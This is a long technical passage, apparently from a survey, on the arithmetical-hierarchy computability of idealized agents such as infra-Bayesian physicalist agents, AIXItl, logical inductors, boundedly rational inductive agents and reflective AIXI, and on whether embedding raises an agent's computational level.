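The agent evaluates a policy by keeping only the triples in which its program follows the policy, then taking the highest expected loss among them. The program has to follow the policy on a history only if the world also runs the program on every earlier part of that history. Without this condition, the agent would have to take into account copies started with false memories, and it could never trust its own memory enough to learn.

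Kosoy and Appel assume that the sets of programs, outputs, physical states, actions and observations are finite, and that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. Any single problem of this kind has a computable solution, because the best policy is a finite table that a program can contain. The arithmetical hierarchy is therefore useful only for classifying the general problem of finding the policy from a description of the hypothesis.

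Suppose the description lists finitely many corners of Θ, all with rational coordinates. Each map s then contributes finitely many linear inequalities, so a policy's worst-case loss is the solution of a linear program. A computer can solve it exactly and detect ties, which makes an exactly optimal policy computable.

The number of maps grows very quickly with the number of programs. Three programs with two outputs each give 8 tables, 256 sets of tables and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 maps. With ten programs there are 1,024 tables, and the number of maps has 3,083 digits. A better method might not need to go through every map, but Kosoy and Appel leave the computational complexity of the transform open.

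The transform also stays computable if a program can only approximate Θ to any requested precision. Kosoy and Appel prove that in the finite case, the transform changes continuously with the hypothesis, and that a smaller hypothesis has a smaller transform. A program can enclose Θ between two rational hypotheses, transform both, and refine them until the two worst-case losses are close enough. An ε-optimal policy is then computable, and an exactly optimal one is Δ⁰₂ because the program may never be able to confirm that two policies tie. If the program can approximate Θ only from outside, it gets only decreasing upper bounds on the loss, so an ε-optimal policy is Δ⁰₂ and an exactly optimal one is Δ⁰₃. Any infra-Bayesian agent with the same access to its hypotheses has these levels, so the condition on all maps does not add a quantifier.

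### Infinitely many states or programs

If physical states form a continuum, the transform is no longer continuous, and evaluating it can require solving the halting problem. Suppose a pointer is at 0.5 if P outputs 0 and at 0.5 + δ if P outputs 1. If δ is positive, the pointer's position depends on P's output, so P certainly runs. If δ is 0, the position is the same for both outputs, and P may not run. Now let δ be 2⁻ᵗ if program n halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. A program can compute δ to any precision. But if the agent's loss is 1 when P does not run and 0 when it does, its worst-case loss is 0 if program n halts and 1 if it does not. Calculating this loss to within 1/3 for every n would solve the halting problem.

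An agent can face the same difficulty when it acts. Suppose one action leads to this pointer, and another leads to a lamp for which the worst-case chance that P doesn't run is exactly 1/2. An agent that always comes within 0.4 of the lowest possible loss would have to choose correctly for every n.

Kosoy and Appel describe the same kind of jump, without the halting program. They report that a weaker property, Scott continuity, which concerns limits approached from one side, still appears to hold. In the pointer example, a program can approximate the loss from above by starting with 1 and changing to 0 if program n halts. If a program could approximate the loss this way in general, ε-optimal policies would be Δ⁰₂ and exactly optimal ones Δ⁰₃. That would require a version of Scott continuity that a program can use, which nobody has proved.

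With infinitely many programs, Γ has as many members as there are real numbers, and there are even more maps from Γ to itself. If one allows only continuous maps, an infinite sequence can encode each of them, but "for every map" still quantifies over infinite objects. Kosoy has proposed a narrower class, in which each entry of the new table depends on finitely many entries of the old one, and each old entry affects finitely many new ones. This class is still uncountable, because each set of entries, finite or infinite, gives a different map that flips exactly those entries.

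Quantifying over numbers is enough in the special case where each α fixes the outputs of only finitely many programs and a program can approximate Θ from outside. If ω fails the condition for some map, finite parts of ω and the map are enough to show it. "For every map" then amounts to "for every finite part of a map", so a single quantifier over numbers covers both the maps and the conditions that describe Θ. Testing whether a given ω belongs to the transform is therefore no harder than testing whether a given measure belongs to Θ.

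The agent also has to find the worst ω. For other infra-Bayesian agents, compactness let a finite search replace a quantifier over measures at this step. Here, however, a limit of measures that pass the test may fail it. Suppose the first set α fixes the output of one program, the second fixes the outputs of two, and so on, so that the limit fixes all of them. Then s(y) can belong to the limit although it belonged to none of the earlier sets. A proof of an upper bound would need a topology that avoids this or a different way to search for the worst case. Without either, it is unknown whether the infinite version lies within the arithmetical hierarchy.

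### The prior and the measure of intelligence

A physicalist agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each with its own Φ. Kosoy and Appel transform each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and average the results using the prior's weights. If the weights are computable and sum to one, a program can approximate the average using only finitely many hypotheses, so the finite case remains computable with a prior.

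Kosoy and Appel suggest a prior that favours simple hypotheses but leave its definition to future work. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy outlines one that follows Solomonoff's construction, with oracle machines in place of ordinary programs. The oracle may give any answers, which represents the uncertainty that a hypothesis leaves open. If Γ and each Φ are finite, a program can approximate such a hypothesis from inside by trying finite sets of oracle answers and recording the machine's outputs. The estimates of the worst-case losses and the weights 2^(−K) can then only rise as the calculation continues, like the estimate of total reward in AIXI's value. This gives upper bounds of Δ⁰₂ for ε-optimal policies and Δ⁰₃ for exactly optimal ones.

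Kosoy has also sketched a prior for infinitely many programs. Each machine has access to two tables, y and y′, and decides whether y′ belongs to α, the set of tables that the world cannot distinguish from y. It may reject y′ only if the two tables differ on at least one of its queries. Each rejection therefore depends on finitely many entries, which is promising for describing α computably. But one then has to enlarge the hypothesis until it meets the theory's consistency conditions, and it is unknown whether this keeps the description computable.

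To compare agents, Kosoy and Appel define the intelligence of a program G as

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G∗)]

G∗ is the policy that G follows, L is the worst-case loss, and π is a policy drawn at random from a fixed distribution. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G, then G's intelligence g is 10 bits. If the distribution gives every computable policy a positive probability, G's own policy can be drawn, so g is always finite. For a simplicity prior over policies, g cannot be much larger than the length of G.

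Ties affect this measure too. Suppose losses are computable and only two policies are possible, each with probability 1/2. G follows one of them. The other has the same loss, plus 2⁻ᵗ if program n halts at step t. Then g is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. Whenever a program can compute the losses and the distribution over policies, it can approximate g from below by eliminating policies it finds to be worse than G. With an endless future, one must also know that G produces an action after every history, which has the same form as the condition that a program halts on every input.

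The definition applies only to agents with source code, so it doesn't cover uncomputable ones. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a physicalist counterpart of AIXI. They expect instead that in the infinite version there are computable agents with arbitrarily high g, but they leave the proof to future work. Such an agent would read its own source code and search by brute force for a policy within ε of the best. This search requires the losses to be computable, which they are not in the pointer example.

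Kosoy mentions to Filan that a Cartesian agent might discover physicalism by itself if its computer could run a short version of its own program. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer that has a halting oracle. Such a computer could run an ε-optimal AIXI, but an exact AIXI would need a stronger oracle for some universal mixtures.

### Preferences against running a program

The bridge transform can show that the world runs a program, but never that it does not. Shrinking the sets α only makes the test discard more weight, so any measure that passes still passes with smaller sets. In the lamp example, P runs with probability at least 0.5, and possibly with certainty.

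An agent that plans for the worst case therefore cannot act on a wish that P not run, because in the worst case P runs whatever the agent does. Its choices can depend only on losses that stay the same or fall as more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle and consider it the strangest consequence of their theory. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death must be the worst outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse. Human preferences seem different, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

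In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version without this principle, based on a construction by Kosoy. It keeps only the maximal measures in the original transform, meaning those whose sets α one cannot enlarge and to which one cannot add weight. It then applies all the maps to these measures again and takes the closed convex hull of the results, together with all smaller measures. In the lamp example, this removes the possibility that P runs with certainty, and P now runs with probability 0.5. An agent can therefore prefer that P not run.

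If the hypothesis has finitely many rational corners, the new transform is computable, because "no other measure in the set is larger" is then a statement about finitely many real numbers, and Tarski's procedure decides all such statements built from addition, multiplication and order. However, a smaller hypothesis no longer always has a smaller transform. In Ogren's example, which has one program and a single physical state, the program does not run if the agent knows nothing about its output, but runs if the agent is certain of it. Enclosing a hypothesis between two others therefore no longer bounds the loss.

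A variation on the lamp shows that this can make the loss uncomputable. A light is red, green or blue:

| Case | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| P outputs 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| P outputs 1, distribution A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P outputs 1, distribution B | 1/2 | 1/2 − δ | δ |

If P outputs 1, the hypothesis allows A, B and all mixtures of them. The agent's loss is 1 if P runs and outputs 0, and 0 otherwise.

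If δ is 0, distribution B equals the distribution for output 0. The world then need not reveal the output, and the maximal measures have no weight on worlds where P runs and outputs 0, so the worst-case loss is 0. If δ is positive, B matches all of the red but not quite all of the green, while A matches all of the green and none of the red. Neither matches more of both colours, so the transform keeps a measure based on each. The measure based on A leaves a weight of 1/2 on red, where P must run, so the worst-case loss is at least 1/2.

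If δ is 2⁻ᵗ when program n halts at step t, and 0 when it never halts, then calculating the loss to within 1/5 would solve the halting problem, even with only one program and three physical states. The original transform would be computable for the same hypothesis. A halting oracle removes the difficulty for any hypothesis with finitely many computable corners, because it can determine which numbers are exactly equal.

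| Hypothesis | Original transform | Ogren's transform |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, rational corners | Computable | Computable |
| Finite, computable corners | Computable | Limit computable, and can require the halting problem |
| Continuous physical states | Can require the halting problem, no upper bound proved | Can require the halting problem, no upper bound proved |
| Infinitely many programs | No upper bound proved | No upper bound proved |

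The extra uncomputability in the second row comes from letting the agent be confident that a program does not run, not from placing the agent inside its world. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still describes a limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

### Learning mathematics with limited computation

According to Kosoy, a physicalist agent cannot in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because an experiment may lead it into a trap from which it cannot recover. It can learn about the outputs of programs by running them, if it has enough computing power and ignores the side effects. Planning is a computation, so an agent that learns enough mathematics can approximate the best plan under its physical prior.

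Her agent has three parts. The Simulator is a universal computer that runs experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses these experiments and, after a training phase of τ steps, writes a program for the Controller, which then interacts with the world. The agent makes no external observations during training.

For each training time τ, Kosoy compares the agent's loss with the lowest loss it could have achieved by changing how the Learner behaves at that τ. The agent succeeds if the average difference over all τ below N tends to zero as N grows. The Learner may need to choose its experiments at random, because otherwise the worst case could include programs that behave differently in exactly the instances the Learner tests.

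This criterion doesn't require the Learner to solve the halting problem. The deadline for learning a hypothesis depends on how long the relevant computations take according to that hypothesis. A hypothesis about a program that never halts gives either a false time limit or none, in which case the criterion sets no deadline for learning it. Kosoy also assumes that every program that halts runs quickly once τ is large enough.

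The Learner is computable, and its results should improve as τ grows, which resembles approximation in the limit. But the criterion, like weak asymptotic optimality, concerns only an average, so the Learner's policies need not converge. Kosoy defines the criterion but does not prove that some algorithm satisfies it. Even such a proof would not by itself show that the ideal physicalist policy is limit computable.

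## Computable agents and what they give up

No computable agent can act well in every computable environment, because for any deterministic program there is an environment like μ that rewards only actions the program doesn't take. A computable agent can therefore have only a weaker guarantee, usually one that compares it only with programs of limited length or speed. Such agents exist both for settings where the agent is outside its environment, as AIXI is, and for settings that refer to the agent itself.

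### AIXItl

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI, also introduced the idea of a time-limited version. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) develops this idea into a full algorithm, AIXItl.

Hutter first considers limiting the environments in ξ to those that programs of at most l bits can compute within t computation steps. The resulting agent still has to plan by going through every possible future, and there are 10⁴⁰ of these with ten actions, ten percepts and a horizon of 20 steps. Its guarantee also covers only comparisons with agents that plan by the same exhaustive method, and Hutter points out that a program using this method plays chess very badly in any reasonable time.

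AIXItl instead limits the programs that choose the actions. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action, along with a number that Hutter calls its claimed reward. This is the program's estimate of how much reward it will collect, on average under ξ, if it stays in control. Since a program could output any number, AIXItl admits it only with a proof that it never overrates itself. The algorithm works as follows:

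1. Before acting, it writes out every string of l_P bits and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
2. At each step, it runs all these programs on the history, for at most t steps each. If a program doesn't finish in time, its claim counts as zero.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

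The search for proofs takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each action takes time of order t · 2^l. If l is 100 bits and t is a million steps, one action takes about 10³⁶ steps. A proof is normally much longer than the program it is about, so the search takes far more steps, about 10³⁰⁷ for proofs of 1,000 bits.

Some programs with good claims do have proofs. Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, so the optimal value is lower semicomputable. A program can therefore approximate this value from below for a fixed time and claim the result. With more time, the claims approach the optimal value.

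Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as every program within the limits on length, time and proof, in the sense that its claim is at least as high after every history. This follows directly from AIXItl taking the highest claim. A program that acts well but doesn't make high claims ranks low by this measure, and a program whose proof is too long is excluded.

For some good programs, there is no proof that they never overrate themselves. Leike uses a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Suppose a candidate claims a reward of 2, when the maximum is 1, if this search ever succeeds. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, so the candidate never overrates itself. But proving this from the axioms would also prove them consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

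A high claim also doesn't ensure that AIXItl will collect the reward. Suppose program A has a plan worth 10 and claims 10, so AIXItl takes the plan's first action. At the next step, A runs out of time and its claim is zero. AIXItl then follows program B, which claims 1 and doesn't continue A's plan. Hutter recognizes the related problem that programs must be able to continue strategies that others started. He expects little trouble when the task divides into separate episodes, such as games of chess.

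Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Since ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, one can instead run the program that approximates it and stop after a fixed time. This also gives a computable agent, and Leike notes that it converges to AIXI as the time grows, while AIXItl does not. But Hutter expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI in some sense. They may disagree because Leike's description keeps the proof length fixed, while Hutter lets it grow. If the length is fixed, only finitely many programs can ever qualify, however much time each one gets.

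### Logical induction

AIXItl needs proofs because its programs output estimates of an uncomputable quantity. One could instead assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

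*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to statements and revises them every day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means a price of 70 cents. Another program slowly publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

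A trader is a program that places an order for shares each day, and it must compute its order for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the conference version of the work, notes that the exact time limit is not crucial. The number of shares a trader buys or sells must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

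We value a trader's shares on a given day under every assignment of true or false to statements that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem is published, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each new share is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

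The prices form a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any computable way of publishing theorems. Each day, the program combines more and more traders into one, scaling down their orders so that none can lose more than a set budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most $1.

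Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. A fixed-point theorem also proves that reflective oracles exist, but an oracle must satisfy infinitely many conditions exactly. Each day's prices involve only finitely many statements and need only be approximately right, so the program can find them by trying one list of rational prices after another.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

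The statements can also be about the prices. Let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, because χₙ is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. Since their orders vary continuously with the price, there is a price in between at which they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 80 cents it will be on.

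A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. For any sequence of statements that a program can write down efficiently, the inductor's current probability approaches the probability it expects to assign at a given later date. Roughly, given that its later probability for a statement will be above 95 per cent, it now considers the statement at least 95 per cent likely. The exact theorem uses a gradual cutoff in place of "above 95 per cent", because statements like χₙ would otherwise be counterexamples.

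Each day's prices are computable. The price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying at a low price and selling at a higher one. The limits are therefore limit computable, but they are not computable. They are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the axioms refute.

Two theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues imply that the limits for Peano arithmetic are exactly as strong as a halting oracle. If a program halts, the axioms prove it, so the probability of "this program halts" tends to 1. If the program doesn't halt, the limit is below 1, because a logical inductor's probability for a statement tends to 1 only if the axioms prove it. With a table of the limits, one could run the program while looking for evidence that the limit is below 1. One of the two searches must succeed, which solves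 the halting problem. Conversely, a halting oracle can calculate any limit-computable number, including these limits, to any precision. The weakest reflective oracles are not as strong as a halting oracle.

So no program can calculate how long to wait before a price is close to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm is impractical.

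Logical inductors also have to give up a kind of generalization. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no reasoner with a computable sequence of beliefs can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of "for every x, ψ(x)" once it has seen that ψ(x) holds for each x. Coherent beliefs with this property are therefore not in Δ⁰₂. A logical inductor does learn to expect no contradiction among Peano arithmetic proofs of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, but its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1.

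### From prediction to choice

A logical inductor makes predictions but doesn't choose actions. An agent could use its prices to estimate the reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reject this design because the agent may have wrong beliefs about actions it doesn't take. If the agent almost never takes an action, traders have almost no chance to profit from a wrong price for its outcome. Choosing at random now and then would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to depend on randomizing.

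Their "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of finitely many options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
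- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it will always eventually have enough wealth for another test. But over the first million rounds, the allowances of all hypotheses together total only about 24. The agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by no more than this total, which is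 at most 0.000024 per round on average.

If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, the whole agent takes time of order g(t) · q(t). Here q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, and is easy enough to compute. For example, if each hypothesis takes time t², the agent can run in time of order t² · log t.

The extra factor is necessary because, if the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends. For the same reason, no BRIA that considers all computable hypotheses is computable, unless only finitely many rounds have both a real choice and an estimate below 1. But with a halting oracle, the auction could skip every program that would never produce a bid, so some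 agent of this kind is in Δ⁰₂.

### Decisions that depend on the agent's choice

Oesterheld and colleagues test their theory on the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always knew its own choice and took the better option would contradict itself. If it knew it would take a₀, a₁ would be worth 1, so it would take a₁. If it knew it would take a₁, a₁ would be worth 0, so it would take a₀.

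A BRIA avoids the contradiction because it learns only from rewards it receives. Every time it takes a₁, it gets 0. A hypothesis that recommends a₀ and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always correct, so the agent can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often. Its average reward must then be at least 1/2 in the long run, so it takes a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Suppose that in the auction one hypothesis recommends a₁, promises 1 and receives an allowance of 1/n in round n. Another recommends a₀, promises 1/2 and has enough wealth to bid it. The first hypothesis wins only once it has saved more than 1/2, and it then loses all its savings because a₁ yields no reward. If it wins in round 1,000, it can next win around round 1,650, and then around round 2,720. The agent never stops testing a₁, but it does so less and less often.

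This agent does badly by the usual standard of regret, which compares its reward with what other options would have given. Whenever it takes a₀, it would have received 1/2 more from a₁. But Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret is clearly harmful. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always gives p/4 more. Always taking the first option therefore yields 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking the second yields only 1/4 with no regret. In the standard Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to take only the opaque box because that choice has led to high rewards.

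The theory predicts much less when two such agents play against each other. They may learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. They may also settle near almost any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure on its own with a fixed action. The theory guarantees each player only this secure amount in the long run.

### Comparing the guarantees

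The computable designs offer different guarantees from Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal AIXI and from the version of BayesExp that keeps exploring:

| Agent | Level | Guarantee | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimal AIXI | Δ⁰₂ | Value within ε of the best possible under ξ | After every history |
| Limit-computable BayesExp | Δ⁰₂ | Average shortfall tends to zero in every computable stochastic environment | In the limit |
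| AIXItl | Δ⁰₁ | No program within the limits has a higher claim | After every history |
| Logical inductor | Δ⁰₁ for each day's prices | No efficient trader gains without limit at limited risk | Over the whole infinite run |
| BRIA with time-limited hypotheses | Δ⁰₁ | Any hypothesis that keeps promising more fails its tests | In the limit |

Guarantees that hold only in the limit don't restrict what happens in any finite period. A logical inductor still meets its criterion if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. A BRIA could take the worst option in each of the first million rounds, start the auction after that, and still satisfy both conditions.

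AIXItl and ε-optimal AIXI have guarantees from the first step, but these concern expected reward under ξ and don't ensure that either agent does well in the world it is actually in. BayesExp's guarantee applies to the actual world if that world is computable, but it allows the agent to fall into a trap at the start.

BRIAs do not plan ahead. If one option gives a reward of 0.6 now but leaves only worthless options in all later rounds, while another gives 0.5 in every round, the first is the better choice under the theory. The agent also tests hypotheses one round at a time, so it may never carry out a plan that yields a reward only after several rounds of following the same hypothesis.

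## Whether embedded agents cost more than Cartesian ones

The known upper bounds don't consistently place embedded agents above Cartesian ones in the arithmetical hierarchy, which is where they would be if putting an agent inside its world always made it harder to compute. Where two levels appear, the first is for exactly optimal behaviour and the second for nearly optimal behaviour. Agents with a reflective oracle have the level shown only if the oracle is limit computable.

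| Agent | Hypotheses | Guarantee | Output | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | One known computable environment | Best value | Deterministic | Δ⁰₂ / Δ⁰₁ | Proved |
| AIXI | Lower semicomputable environments | Best value under ξ | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
| Iterative AIXI | As for AIXI | Best iterative value under ξ | Deterministic | Δ⁰₄ / Δ⁰₃ | Proved |
| Knowledge-seeking, fixed horizon | As for AIXI | Most entropy or information | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
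| BayesExp | As for AIXI | Average shortfall tends to zero | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | Credal sets approximated from outside | Best worst-case value | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Unreviewed derivation |
| Reflective AIXI | Machines with a reflective oracle | Best value under its mixture | Randomized | Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
| Thompson sampling with an oracle | As for reflective AIXI | Nearly best responses in the limit | Randomized | Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
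| Self-AIXI with an oracle | Such machines, for its world and for itself | Best current action, given its self-prediction | Randomized | Δ⁰₂ | Proved |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Joint distributions from such machines | Best current action, given its self-prediction | Randomized | Δ⁰₂ | Follows from Wyeth's construction |
| Joint AIXI | Lower semicomputable joint distributions | Best value under its mixture | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Follows from the proofs for AIXI |
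| Physicalist agent, finite | Sets of measures approximated from outside | Lowest worst-case loss | Deterministic | Δ⁰₃ / Δ⁰₂ | Unreviewed derivation |
| Physicalist agent, infinite | As for the finite case | Lowest worst-case loss | Deterministic | Unknown | Open |
| AIXItl | Programs of limited length, time and proof | Highest claim | Deterministic | Δ⁰₁ | Proved |
| Logical inductor | Efficient traders | No trader exploits its prices | Deterministic | Δ⁰₁ | Proved |
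| BRIA | Time-limited programs | Hypotheses that keep promising more fail their tests | Deterministic | Δ⁰₁ | Proved |

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions and AIXI does not, but they have the same bounds. The bound for Self-AIXI with an oracle is lower than the bound for exact AIXI. But most of these agents differ in several ways, so the table alone cannot show how embedding affects computability.

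### Why embedding seems to cost more

jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, introduces reflective oracles with the problem of a Solomonoff inductor whose environment contains the inductor itself. Solomonoff induction is designed for computable environments, and this one is not computable. One can turn the problem into a general argument that embedding must raise an agent's level:

- An embedded agent has to model its world, which includes the agent.
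- A model of an agent is at least as hard to compute as the agent.
- By Turing's argument, no machine can predict every machine as powerful as itself, so the two cannot be equally hard.
- The agent must therefore be on a higher level than one that leaves itself out of its model.

An agent may have good reason to model itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that other agents may be forming beliefs about it, and it has to take those beliefs into account to predict those agents. But an embedded agent does not have to model itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the agent's own behaviour open, and a BRIA learns only from the rewards it receives. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives the example of an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed local rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain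 pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the patch and destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, whether or not it contains a model of itself.

An exact model of a deterministic agent is at least as hard to compute as the agent, because one can read the agent's actions from it. A partial or approximate model may be much easier. Even an exact model need not be harder than the agent, and one can use it without running the agent. Two players who simulate each other never finish, since each simulation contains another, but Wyeth and colleagues note that their method for estimating a machine's completed probabilities only queries the oracle and doesn't simulate the machine.

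Turing's argument concerns the prediction of a whole class of machines. A single machine can predict itself correctly, for example by always taking α and predicting that it will. But no limit-computable predictor can be right about every limit-computable deterministic policy. If one were, we could define a policy that, at the nth history, does the opposite of what the predictor predicts for the nth policy. This policy would also be limit computable, and the predictor would be wrong about it.

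A limit-computable agent therefore cannot exactly predict all the policies on its own level. Reflective AIXI does not need to predict them all, because its class leaves out some limit-computable environments but includes the agents that are optimal for the class. Machines in the class that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts cause no contradiction, because the oracle answers questions about them at random.

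### Endless growth within one level

Even if self-modelling made an agent strictly harder to compute, the agent could stay at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For example, Δ⁰₂ contains infinitely many degrees of difficulty between the computable problems and the halting problem.

*The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* extends the notion of a PA oracle to machines that already have an oracle X. An oracle P is PA relative to X if it can compute a member of every nonempty Π⁰₁ class definable with X. P can then extend every partial function with values 0 and 1 that machines with X compute to a total function, while machines with X cannot extend all of them. The low basis theorem also holds relative to X, so if X is low, some low oracle includes X and is PA relative to it.

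Starting without an oracle, we can repeat this step forever. Each oracle is strictly stronger than the one before, but all of them are low and therefore limit computable. The next part shows how to use each oracle to build an agent whose environments include everything that machines with the previous oracle can produce, including the previous agent. Each agent can thus model all the earlier ones, and all of them are in Δ⁰₂. The agent's level need not rise after the first step, even if we keep widening the class of environments, as AIXI's exclusion from its own class seems to require.

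### Why embedding seems to cost less

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes nearly the opposite claim. Some reflective oracle is limit computable, so reflective AIXI has a randomized anytime algorithm, a better computability result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. The paper concludes that reflective AIXI addresses concerns about embedding and suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI.

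The comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that embedding causes the advantage. The advantage exists only for exact optimality, because the ε-optimal version of AIXI is also limit computable. Besides being able to model agents like itself, reflective AIXI differs from AIXI in how it handles missing probability and ties. When programs stop producing output, its oracle assigns the lost probability to possible next outputs, whereas AIXI treats it as a world without further reward. Reflective AIXI may also choose either action in a tie. Finding out which difference matters requires a Cartesian agent that handles missing probability and ties as reflective AIXI does.

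### A Cartesian agent with completed beliefs

The following derivation is new and unreviewed. It gives AIXI a completion of its universal mixture ξ. A completion is a full probability measure that assigns every percept sequence at least as much probability as ξ does, whatever actions the agent takes. As before, percepts may not depend on later actions.

We can complete ξ by assigning all the missing probability to a zero-reward percept that repeats forever. The added futures contain no reward, so AIXI's choices stay the same and AIXI is optimal for this completion. Other completions lead to different Cartesian agents with the same hypotheses.

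Consider all pairs of a completion and a deterministic policy that is exactly optimal for it. If we write each pair as an infinite sequence of bits, the pairs form a nonempty Π⁰₁ class, because a program can eventually detect every kind of error:

- If the supposed completion gives some percepts less probability than ξ, the lower bounds on ξ eventually exceed it.
- If its probabilities don't add up correctly, finitely many digits are enough to show this.
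- If the policy takes an action that is worse than another, sufficiently precise estimates of the two values reveal the difference.

The program never has to confirm that two actions are tied, because it may take either one if they are. It can estimate their values to any precision if it can bound how much the distant future contributes to them, as it can with geometric discounting.

By the low basis theorem, some pair in the class is low. The completed agent therefore has a deterministic policy that is exactly optimal for its beliefs and limit computable, but cannot be used to solve the halting problem. If the agent has to break ties in a fixed order, its policy may no longer be low, but it is still Δ⁰₂. This is because a machine with access to the table can confirm that α is strictly better than β whenever that is true, and since the table is low, a halting oracle can decide all such claims.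 Leike and Hutter prove the corresponding result for AIMU, which needs no table because its environment is a computable measure.

The completed agent still learns like AIXI. Its mixture gives every computable environment at least as much weight as ξ does, so its estimates of its own policy's value converge to the true values. It is also still incomputable, because the proof that uses the environment μ, which rewards only deviations from the agent's policy, works for any mixture that gives μ positive weight.

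The result does not contradict the proof that exact AIXI is not limit computable for some mixture. In that proof, an environment runs a search and gives no further percepts if the search fails. AIXI has to value this silence at zero, but a completed agent may expect percepts and rewards instead. The lower level requires a completion with a low table, not just any completion. Solomonoff's normalization also yields a full measure, but the general method places the exact agent for it only in Δ⁰₃.

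Completing the predictions can make an agent overvalue actions that end its percepts. Suppose pressing a button stops all percepts forever. To the extent that AIXI believes in this environment, it expects no reward after pressing the button. A completion may assign the missing probability to a reward of 1 at every step, which makes the button look attractive. The agent never receives evidence against this belief, because no percepts follow. Reflective AIXI has the same weakness, since its oracle may also complete the predictions of a machine that outputs nothing in any way.

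### How strong the two kinds of beliefs are

Computing a completion of ξ requires the same oracle strength as computing a reflective oracle. The completions form a nonempty Π⁰₁ class, so every PA oracle can compute one of them, and so can the table of any reflective oracle. Conversely, every completion has PA degree.

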